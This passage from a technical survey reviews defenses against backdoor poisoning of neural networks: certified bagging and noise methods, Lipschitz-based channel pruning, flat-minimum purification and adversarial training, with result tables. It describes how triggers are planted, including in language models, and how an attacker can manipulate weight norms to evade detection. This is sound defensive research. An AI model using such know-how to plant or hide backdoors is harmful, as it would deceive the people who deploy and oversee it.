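*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random flips to cover changes to the test image as well. It draws k training examples, then changes each of their features (such as a pixel), their labels, and each feature of the test input to a random other value with some fixed probability. The smoothed classifier trained on poisoned data is guaranteed to give an input with the trigger the same answer that it would have given the clean input if trained on clean data. This holds if the attacker poisons at most r training examples and changes at most s features in any one of them and at most s in the test input.

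Most of this work derives its certificate from the same worst-case calculation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with four possible outcomes of the random sampling and flipping. Suppose that poisoning leaves the probabilities of two outcomes, 50% in total, unchanged, lowers a third from 40% to 10%, and raises the fourth from 10% to 40%. Before the poisoning, the procedure gives the leading answer 95% of the time. In the worst case, this answer depends as much as possible on the outcome that becomes rarer, so it appears on all of the first three outcomes, which make up 90%, and on half of the fourth. After the poisoning, it appears 50% + 10% + 20% = 80% of the time, which is still a majority, so the poisoning can't change the answer.

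In practice there are far too many outcomes to consider individually, so Zhang and colleagues group those whose probabilities change by the same factor, which leaves a manageable number of groups.

BagFlip did far better than the two earlier defenses on tasks with two categories. The attacker could change one pixel or the label of each image in the first task, and one pixel per image in the other two. BagFlip also used a different amount of noise in the first task than in the other two.

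| Task | Method | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy with no poisoned examples | Certified accuracy with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Wang and colleagues | 98% | 36% | 0% (0.5% poisoned) |
| Digits 1 and 7 | BagFlip | 97% | 81% | 60% (0.5% poisoned) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% (1.5% poisoned) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | BagFlip | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% (1.5% poisoned) |
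| Two CIFAR-10 categories | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% (0.1% poisoned) |
| Two CIFAR-10 categories | BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% (0.1% poisoned) |

The first comparison is not quite fair, since Wang and colleagues had only 100 training images. The good results also depend on the attacker changing very little. In tests on all ten digits where the attacker could change only the training data, by one pixel in each of 1% of the images, BagFlip certified 46% of test images and plain bagging certified none. When the attacker could change eight or more pixels per image, plain bagging did better, because the flips no longer hid the changes but still made the images harder to learn from. Against backdoors on the full CIFAR-10 dataset or the large malware dataset EMBER, BagFlip's certified radius was almost zero.

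### How far can the vote move?

BagFlip's calculation works for one kind of noise, and each new kind would need a new derivation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a general method. It describes an attacker by separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and the size of the changes to each one's features, to its label, and to the test input. The attacker may alter examples but not add or delete any. The defender draws a random sample of the training data, adds any of several kinds of noise to it, and adds noise to the test input.

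An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. The simplest example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here the distributions describe what the defender's random procedure produces with and without the attack. If their total variation is at most τ, the attack can change the probability of any event by at most τ, including the event that the trained model answers "5". The leading answer's probability, pA, can fall by at most τ and the runner-up's, pB, can rise by at most τ, so the attack cannot change the leading answer if pA − pB > 2τ.

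One of Rose and Oprea's examples combines bagging with Gaussian noise. If a sample contains s poisoned images, each moved by a distance of at most ε, then the whole sample has moved by at most ε√s. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation between the moved and unmoved samples is then at most 2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

τ = Σₛ P(s) · (2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1),

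where P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned images.

If the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the images, and k = 100 and σ = 0.5, about 61% of samples contain no poisoned image, 30% contain one and 9% contain more. Bagging alone has to count every sample that contains a poisoned image as a lost vote, so τ is 0.39 and the leading answer needs a lead of 79 percentage points. With noise, a sample with one poisoned image counts as only part of a lost vote. If ε = 1, it counts as 0.68 of a vote, which lowers τ to 0.28 and the required lead to 57 points. If ε = 2, it counts as 0.95, and the required lead is 76 points, almost as much as for bagging alone.

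Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in their MNIST experiments, where σ was also 0.5 and the attacker left the labels and the test image alone. The defense tolerated many more poisoned images than bagging when ε was 1, but only slightly more when ε was 2. A defender could add more noise to counter larger triggers, but the models would then learn less from each image. Beyond some point, it is better to add no noise and rely on sampling.

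A trigger in the test image adds to the distance. If its size is at most t, ε√s in the formula becomes √(ε²s + t²). With ε = t = 1 in the example above, τ rises to 0.75, so the leading answer would have to win by 150 percentage points, which is impossible. Total variation is too crude for this case. Rose and Oprea get better certificates from hockey-stick divergences, which compare an event's probability under one distribution with a multiple of its probability under the other. Using many multiples at once shows in much more detail how the vote can shift.

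With these, they certified over 45% of test images of 1s and 7s when the attacker had poisoned 2% of the training images without falsifying any labels. The changes to both training and test images could be of size up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once poisoning passed 0.5%. Jia and colleagues count about 13,000 training images of these two digits, so 2% is about 260. RAB's noise has to mask all 260 changes at once, whereas a sample of 100 images contains about two of them.

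Noise in the labels was less useful. Rose and Oprea randomized one label in ten, which improved on plain bagging only in the tasks with two categories. They point out that an image with many altered pixels is still recognizable, but its label is the model's only information about what the image shows.

Adding the noise during training can also limit each example's influence. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from privacy research that caps how far any one example can push the weights in a training step and then adds Gaussian noise to the step. The paper combines this method's guarantee with noise on the test image to obtain certificates against backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Estimating the vote still requires training many models, and the models can lose accuracy.

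### Training thousands of models

All these methods need many models, because the defender has to estimate pA and pB from the models' votes. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one graphics processor to train 1,000 MNIST models, which are tiny by current standards. The certificates can also take a lot of time or memory to compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Wang and colleagues' method would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory on the full MNIST dataset. BagFlip needed two hours on a single processor core.

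The defender can use the same models for many test images, but not an unlimited number. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the votes are a random sample. To be 99.9% sure that every certificate is right, the defender has to divide the remaining 0.1% chance of error among the test images, so each additional image loosens the bounds on pA and pB slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a defender using a probabilistic method like theirs has to retrain the models after a fixed number of predictions. Splitting the data into fixed parts avoids this because it involves no random sampling.

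Nearest-neighbor classifiers, a simple kind of model, don't need repeated training. They give an input the most common label among the few training examples most similar to it. Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the exact smoothed answer in about 2.5 seconds per input. On a dataset of emails, each described by 57 numbers, the classifier recognized spam with 98.4% accuracy and had a certified accuracy of 33–42% on emails containing a trigger. On raw images, its certified accuracy was below 2%.

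These defenses are hard to apply to large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a behavior with 250 documents. Suppose a defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. In the worst case, each poisoned document is in a different part and moves one vote from the leading answer to its rival. Certifying the vote against 250 poisoned documents would then require more than 500 language models, even if all of them agreed before the attack, and each would train on less than 0.2% of the data. A majority vote also needs a short list of possible answers, which open-ended writing does not have. TextGuard and Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing adapt some of these ideas to text classifiers.

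The defender also has to run the training. A company that buys a finished model can't check whether the supplier trained thousands of models on separately randomized data, and a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor after training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model with RAB or bagging protects only against poison in the fine-tuning data. The certificate compares two training runs that start from the same downloaded weights, so if those weights already contain a backdoor, both runs can produce the attacker's answer.

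## Limiting how strongly a network can respond: Lipschitz bounds, pruning and flat minima

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot rerun its training a thousand times but has its weights. The weights determine how much any change to the input can alter the output, so a defender can use them to find parts of the network that respond unusually strongly, then weaken or remove those parts. This can take seconds instead of days, but it usually provides no certificate because computable bounds on a large network's response tend to be far too loose.

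### Multiplying the layers

A simple neural network alternates between two steps. It multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds constants, then applies a fixed function to each number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest value of ‖Wz‖/‖z‖ over all nonzero z. If one layer can at most triple a distance and the next can at most quadruple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 12. For n layers,

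L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

This bound is safe but can be far too large, because it is calculated as if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the input is two numbers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer swaps these factors. Both layers have a spectral norm of 4, so the bound is 16, but together they only double each number, so the true constant is 2. At a margin of 2, the certified radius is 0.71 using the true constant but only 0.09 using the bound. With ten such pairs of layers in a row, the true constant is about 1,000 and the bound is about a trillion.

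Real networks show the same gap. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) examined networks with five hidden layers that classified MNIST digits. The true constants were very close to the spectral norm of all the matrices multiplied together (2 in the example above), rather than to the product of the separate norms. Their method finds tighter upper bounds by solving an optimization problem that accounts for how ReLU can behave. The faster versions took about 4 and 12 minutes on a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, which they split into smaller pieces. The most accurate version is impractical for even modestly large networks.

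### Cutting out the most sensitive channels

Zheng and colleagues apply the bound to parts of a network instead of the whole. Each layer of an image network computes many channels, and each channel is a map of how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. A channel that detects a trigger should react strongly to a small change. For channel k in layer l, with weights wₖ, multiplying norms gives the bound

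‖wₖ‖ · ‖Wₗ₋₁‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether Lipschitz bounds are related to backdoors by planting a backdoor in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and measuring how much each channel's output changed on average when they added the trigger. The channels whose outputs changed far more than the rest usually had abnormally high Lipschitz bounds.

Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, prove part of this connection by showing that a channel's average change cannot exceed its Lipschitz bound times the average size of the trigger. A channel with a low bound therefore can't react strongly to a small trigger. But a high bound doesn't prove that a channel responds to the trigger, because the channel may be sensitive to something useful.

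The defense, Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP), has three steps:

1. Compute the norm of each channel's own weights. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so those factors make no difference to the comparison.
2. Find the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms within the layer.
3. Set the weights of every channel with a norm above μ + u·s to zero.

If the norms in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then u = 3 removes every channel with a norm above 1.6. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. CLP needs no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It is fast partly because it uses a small matrix to approximate the norm of each convolution, the operation that produces a channel. Computing the exact norm would require a very large matrix.

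They compared CLP with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a few clean images. The figures are averages over seven attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on 500 clean images | 92.5% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 93.4% | 2.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 63.4% | 97.5% |
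| Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean images | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 62.4% | 1.9% |

The attacks included one that warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, and others that give every image its own trigger. These are hard for defenses that search for one fixed pattern. The highest attack success rate against CLP in these tests was 9.9%, from one of the attacks with per-image triggers.

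### How much to prune, and what pruning leaves

The results depend on u. As Zheng and colleagues lowered it, the attack success rate usually fell close to zero well before clean accuracy began to drop, which suggests that backdoor channels do stand out. Any u from 3 to 5 worked against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. The safe range was narrowest for an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, possibly because its channels have less extreme norms. The best u also varied with the network's design. It was about 9 for VGG-16, a value that failed on the other networks, but 3 to 4 was reasonable for most. With u near zero, CLP removed almost every channel, and for some attacks the success rate rose back to 100%, presumably because the pruned network gave the attacker's answer for every input.

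A defender without the trigger has to choose u without seeing when the backdoor has gone.

Wan and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that pruning too much lowers accuracy while pruning too little leaves the attack working. Their evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. When the server applied CLP to each copy before averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack called 3DFed was 69.3%, compared with 85.1% for Wan and colleagues' own defense. This supports the claim that pruning can lower accuracy. The evidence that the attack survives pruning is much weaker, because the attack success rate after pruning never exceeded 16.7%, and even a clean model scores about 10% on that measure in this experiment, which has ten categories. Repeatedly pruning a model during training is also harsher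 than pruning it once after training.

Wan and colleagues' defense, MARS, uses the same norms differently. It collects the highest 5% from each layer of each copy, sorts the copies into two groups and, if the groups differ enough, discards the one with the larger norms. They also tested it against an attacker who knows this and penalizes large norms during training. With a strong enough penalty, the malicious copies had smaller norms than the honest ones, and MARS discarded nearly every honest copy. This shows that an attacker can manipulate the quantity that CLP relies on. It doesn't show that a hidden backdoor can survive the penalty, because the final model put every image, including ordinary ones, in the attacker's category. Keeping the group with more copies, instead of the one with smaller norms, defeated the attack, but this assumes that most participants are honest.

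Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BAN* that Zheng and colleagues do not properly work out how a channel's Lipschitz constant relates to the network's, which is the constant that robustness theorems use. This gap matters in practice. Suppose a trigger changes one channel by 10. The next layer receives a change of length 10, and CLP has a good chance of finding the channel responsible. If the trigger instead changes 100 channels by 1 each, the change also has length 10, but no channel stands out. Even after CLP removes the outliers, the product of the remaining norms may still be too large to give a useful certified radius. CLP quickly and effectively removes the kind of backdoor that ordinary poisoning tends to create, but it does not make the network smooth.

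### Training a whole network under a limit

One can get a smooth network by restricting every weight matrix throughout training so that its Lipschitz bound never exceeds a chosen value. This is difficult for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer uses attention to update each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens. The mixing proportions depend on products of the inputs, which can grow without limit, so standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Each layer also adds its output to its input. Even if the layer has a constant of 1, the sum can double the distance between two inputs, and twelve such layers can multiply it by 4,096.

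In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) scaled down the products in attention and replaced the sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average. With N layers, the new vector is (N − 1)/N times the old one plus 1/N times the layer's output. This average cannot stretch distances if the layer doesn't. They also removed the usual steps that rescale vectors between layers. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm had grown too large, scaling down either the whole matrix or only the directions it stretched most.

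This worked on a small scale. A transformer with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. The results for models with 145 million weights, trained on text from the internet, were very different:

| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
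| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

At a margin of 2, the guarantee from the first section gives a radius of 0.14 for a Lipschitz bound of 10, and about 10⁻²⁶⁴ for a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The second radius is far smaller than the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, so it provides no useful guarantee.

Even 0.14 is too high, because Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root mean square, which is straight-line length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Such a model scores about 50,000 possible next tokens. The top score can fall by 1 and the runner-up rise by 1 with a root mean square change of only 0.006 across all the scores. With a bound of 10, the guarantee therefore covers changes of only up to about 0.0006 in the vectors that represent the input tokens. Those vectors have a root mean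 square of up to 1, and swapping one word for an unrelated one usually changes a vector by an amount of that order, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a one-word trigger.

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is almost certainly a huge overestimate. The model's internal values never exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. A better estimation method might give a much smaller bound. The accurate model may well be fairly smooth, but nobody can prove it until someone finds a method that works at this scale.

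### Would a Lipschitz limit keep a backdoor out?

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a low Lipschitz bound helps against adversarial examples. They trained two small image networks to the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger attacks than the other did. They did not test backdoors, so the experiment does not show whether a Lipschitz bound stops a network from learning one from poisoned data.

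The margin guarantee answers part of that question. Let a clean image have margin m₁ for the right answer and its triggered copy have margin m₂ for the attacker's answer. Each image has a certified radius, and the two regions cannot overlap, because no image can have two answers. The size t of the trigger must therefore be at least the sum of the two radii, which means that

m₁ + m₂ ≤ √2 · L · t.

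For the one-pixel trigger on digits, t is 1. With L = 10, the two margins can add up to 14, which leaves plenty of room for a backdoor. With L = 1, they can add up to only 1.4, so the network cannot be confident about both images. A white patch of 5 by 5 pixels has a size of 5, which raises the total at L = 1 to 7. Blocking it would take a much lower limit or much larger margins on clean images. But some handwritten 1s and 7s are probably no more than 5 apart, so the same bound would restrict how confidently the network can tell them apart. A Lipschitz limit therefore mainly hinders triggers that are small compared with the differences between genuine categories.

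### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

The poor accuracy of the transformer with a bound of 10 could have come from its design, size or training, or from the task itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, rule out the general idea of a Lipschitz transformer as the cause. They consider functions of one token and its context whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the token and at most C in the context. They prove that, on any bounded set of inputs, a transformer that obeys the same limits can approximate any such function arbitrarily closely.

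Their design treats each layer as a step downhill on a bowl-shaped surface. Two points that descend the same bowl in small enough steps never get farther apart, so the layer cannot stretch distances. The largest step size that guarantees this depends on the inputs that reach the layer, and Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to compute or certify in practice. The theorem also covers only functions that output a single number, and it does not establish how large the transformer must be or whether training would produce it.

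It also doesn't imply that predicting language is a smooth task. Furuya and colleagues treat the context as an evenly weighted collection of tokens, and measure a change to it by how much weight has to move and how far. Replacing one of 1,000 tokens with a token at distance d from it moves a thousandth of the weight, so the output can change by at most C·d/1,000 through the context. If C is small, a trigger word in a long prompt could have almost no effect, but the same would be true of a word like "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

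### Sharp minima

Some defenders look for smoothness with respect to the weights instead of the inputs. Training searches for weights that minimize the loss, a measure of how badly the model's answers fit the data. The minimum it finds is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they do not. Sharpness can be measured with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

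Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored models sit in sharper minima than clean ones. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with and without poisoned data and measured the curvature of the loss using its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The clean network's Hessian had a largest eigenvalue of 20 and a trace of 130, while a backdoored network's had 616 and 7,098. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum, moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature adds about 0.1 to the clean network's loss and 3.1 to the backdoored network's. Guessing evenly among ten categories gives a loss of 2.3.

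Three other attacks showed the same pattern, and the sharpness grew during training as the networks learned both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Karim and colleagues attribute the sharpness to fitting two different kinds of data at once. However, the backdoored network in the detailed comparison was also less accurate on clean images (89.6% against 95.2%), so some of its extra sharpness may reflect a worse overall fit.

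If sharpness comes with the backdoor, moving the model to a flatter minimum might remove both. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues (2023) fine-tunes the model on clean images with sharpness-aware minimization. Each step finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that worst point. Karim and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that this one lowers accuracy on clean images and is slow because each step runs the network forward twice.

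Karim and colleagues' alternative, Fisher Information guided Purification, fine-tunes the model on a clean set 0.1–10% the size of the training data and adds two penalties to the loss. Both use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the model's predictions depend on each of its weights. One penalty pushes the model toward a flatter minimum, and the other discourages large changes to the weights that matter most for clean data. Another version runs almost five times as fast by keeping each weight matrix's main directions fixed and adjusting only how strongly the matrix stretches along them. Karim and colleagues tested the approach against 14 attacks on 11 datasets, including video and language generation, and report better results than earlier defenses.

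### Noise on the neurons

BAN, by Xu and colleagues, also disturbs the weights, but in proportion to their size. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its added constant by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ limited to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and chosen to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. A backdoored model then tends to give the attacker's answer, because the noise activates the shortcut that the trigger normally activates, whereas a clean model makes errors of all kinds. The defender can therefore see signs of the backdoor without having the trigger.

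To remove the backdoor, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model so that it gives correct answers both with and without the noise, minimizing

(loss without noise) + 0.5 · (loss with noise).

They used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on each of the larger datasets.

| Dataset | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
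|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BAN | 92.4% | 2.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 59.2% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fine-tuning | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BAN | 52.8% | 0.6% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | None | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | Fine-tuning | 69.2% | 0.7% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | BAN | 71.6% | 1.5% |

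On the larger datasets, ordinary fine-tuning removed these three backdoors about as well as BAN did, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of the noise. Most of the lost accuracy there seems to come from fine-tuning on so few images. Adding the noise worked much better than fine-tuning alone against the two simplest attacks on CIFAR-10. For a trigger blended into the whole image, fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 99.99%, while BAN cut it to 4.1%. BAN did less well against the same attack on a vision transformer, where 26% of triggered images were still classified as the attacker intended and clean accuracy fell from 85% to 79%.

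### Why flat is not the same as smooth

Flatness describes what happens when the weights change and the inputs stay the same, whereas a trigger changes the input and leaves the weights the same. The effects of these two kinds of change are related, as Newhouse and colleagues note, because changing an early layer's weights changes the inputs to later layers, and the effect on the output depends on how sensitive those layers are to their inputs. But a model can be insensitive to one kind of change and sensitive to the other.

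Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) returns any positive x unchanged whether w₁ = w₂ = 1 or w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both versions respond identically to every input, with or without a trigger, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the first version's output by 10% and doubles the second's. BAN's noise avoids this particular problem because it changes weights by a percentage, which has the same effect on both versions.

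All these methods measure the loss on clean images. A model's loss can be flat on those images even if the model still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, and an attacker who controls the training could also aim for a flat minimum. Flattening a model often removes backdoors in experiments, probably because ordinary poisoning leaves them dependent on fragile weights. But it provides no radius within which a trigger must fail, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that their method will always remove the backdoor.

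## Adversarial training on images: when worst-case smoothness blocks a backdoor and when it helps one

Xu and colleagues fine-tune a network against harmful changes to its weights. Adversarial training, an older and much more common method, applies the same idea to the inputs. At each step, it searches for the change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the original label. Researchers developed it to protect models without backdoors from adversarial examples. Experiments conflict on how it affects backdoors. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% or less in one experiment but raised it from 4% to 65% in another.

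### Training on the worst change

Let xᵢ be a training image with label yᵢ, let f be the network with weights θ, and let ℓ be the loss. The defender chooses a perturbation class and writes B(xᵢ) for all the versions of xᵢ that it allows. Adversarial training aims for

min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ B(xᵢ)} ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ).

The inner maximum picks the worst allowed version of each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to do well on those versions. Finding the true maximum is too hard for a large network, so a search called projected gradient descent approximates it. The search calculates which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, moves every value a small step that way, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats. A better search might find a worse change, so the method doesn't certify that the network withstands every allowed change. Some defenses for language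 models apply the same objective to hidden states.

Gu and colleagues' one-pixel trigger shows why adversarial training might stop a backdoor. The corner pixel is dark in every ordinary digit, so a network can respond to a bright corner in any way without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) call this freedom memorization capacity, defined as the number of separate regions outside the ordinary data on which a type of model can give any combination of answers while staying correct on the ordinary data. For tasks with two categories, they prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity, counted over the regions that allowed triggers can reach, is at least one. A linear classifier with d inputs has a capacity of at least d − s if the ordinary data vary in only s directions and the attacker may add any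 pattern.

Adversarial training removes some of this freedom. If the allowed perturbations include brightening the corner, the search can brighten the corner of a correctly labeled 1, and the network then has to learn to classify the result as a 1.

### A trigger inside the perturbation class

Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST. They added a faint X to the top left corner of some training images, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and gave those images a false label. The adversarial training also allowed changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel value, so the X was within the perturbation class. The table shows the results when the false label was 0. Robust training error is the share of training images for which the search found an allowed change that made the network's output differ from the label.

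| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Robust training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

In repeats of the experiment with each of the ten digits as the false label, the attack success rate after adversarial training never exceeded 6%. Error on clean test images rose from 2% to 3% at most levels of poisoning, and to about 6% at the highest.

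The training error rises by almost exactly the share of images that were poisoned, which suggests that the network gave nearly all of them their true labels. The search can add an X to any clean 1, and training still requires the network to output "1", but the poisoned 1s with the same X are labeled "0". No network can fit both labels, and the clean 1s outnumber the poisoned ones, so training favors the true label.

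This contradiction also makes a high robust training error a warning sign. Manoj and Blum prove that a defender who has enough data and can minimize the robust training error will, with high probability, either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or have grounds to reject the data as corrupted. The theorem assumes that the defender knows which changes leave the true answer the same, and that the attacker's trigger is one of them. Ordinary training doesn't provide this warning, because its training error stayed at about 1% and its robust training error at 100% whether or not the data was poisoned.

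In practice, the defender also has to know what the error would be on clean data. Poisoning 250 of 50,000 images, as Grosse and colleagues did in some experiments, would raise the error by about half a percentage point. The figures in the table come from samples of 5,000 images and have a margin of error of about two points.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger is statistically about as hard as filtering enough poisoned examples out of the training set. A method for one can be turned into a method for the other. A defender may therefore succeed without looking for poisoned examples, but the resulting classifier contains enough information to identify many of them.

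### A trigger outside it

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, reached the opposite result with a different attack. They put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images, all of them correctly labeled images from the attacker's category. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. Adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value on MNIST and 8 brightness steps out of 255 on the other two datasets.

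| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

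The pattern held for a watermark, for a trigger that removes all blue from a small region, and for stickers placed in random corners. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues found the same effect with larger networks, with a weaker search for the worst change, and with changes limited by straight-line distance. Attack success also rose, from 36.3% to 92.4%, when they trained an MNIST network with interval bound propagation, which certifies robustness by calculating bounds on the outputs over the whole perturbation class instead of searching for the worst change.

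Their explanation starts with the many faint patterns in photographs that predict the right category but that a small change can erase or reverse. An ordinary network can use these patterns to classify the poisoned images, which are correctly labeled, so it relies little on the sticker. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive small changes, including the sticker, which always appears with the same label.

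The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Weng and colleagues support it with maps of which pixels most affected the network's answer for one ImageNet photograph, with and without the trigger. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, considered this too weak. The meta-review, which summarizes the reviewers' discussion, contains a narrower possible explanation, that robust models use different features and so pick up triggers that agree with the label more readily. The missing-blue trigger also fits Weng and colleagues' mechanism poorly, since they describe it as a non-robust feature.

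The same dependence can help a defender who looks for the trigger. When Weng and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to CIFAR-10 networks with a complicated watermark trigger, it lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary network had learned from falsely labeled images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labeled images. But Neural Cleanse did recover a recognizable part of the watermark from an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

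*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that some classification tasks allow both a defense against adversarial examples and a backdoor that the model's recipient cannot remove. It also proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: that kind of defense, that kind of backdoor, or an attack that fools every defender with given resources.

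### Matching the class to the trigger

The difference in labels between the two experiments doesn't fully explain their conflicting results. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that adversarial training with limits on pixel changes also failed against patches on falsely labeled images. Whether the allowed changes could disrupt the trigger mattered more than the labels.

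Neighboring squares in a black-and-white checkerboard patch differ by 255 brightness steps. If the search can change each value by at most 8 steps, it can only narrow the difference to 239, which leaves the checkerboard plainly visible in every altered copy. By contrast, a picture blended into the whole image at one-tenth strength changes each value by at most about 25 steps, and usually by much less, so the search can cancel a large part of it.

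Gao and colleagues also tried spatial changes, which shift pixels slightly instead of making them lighter or darker. These can smear a small checkerboard until little of it is left. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, including random changes that reduce clean accuracy about as much as the worst-case ones.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
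| Checkerboard patch | Worst pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Worst spatial changes | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random spatial changes | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Worst pixel changes up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
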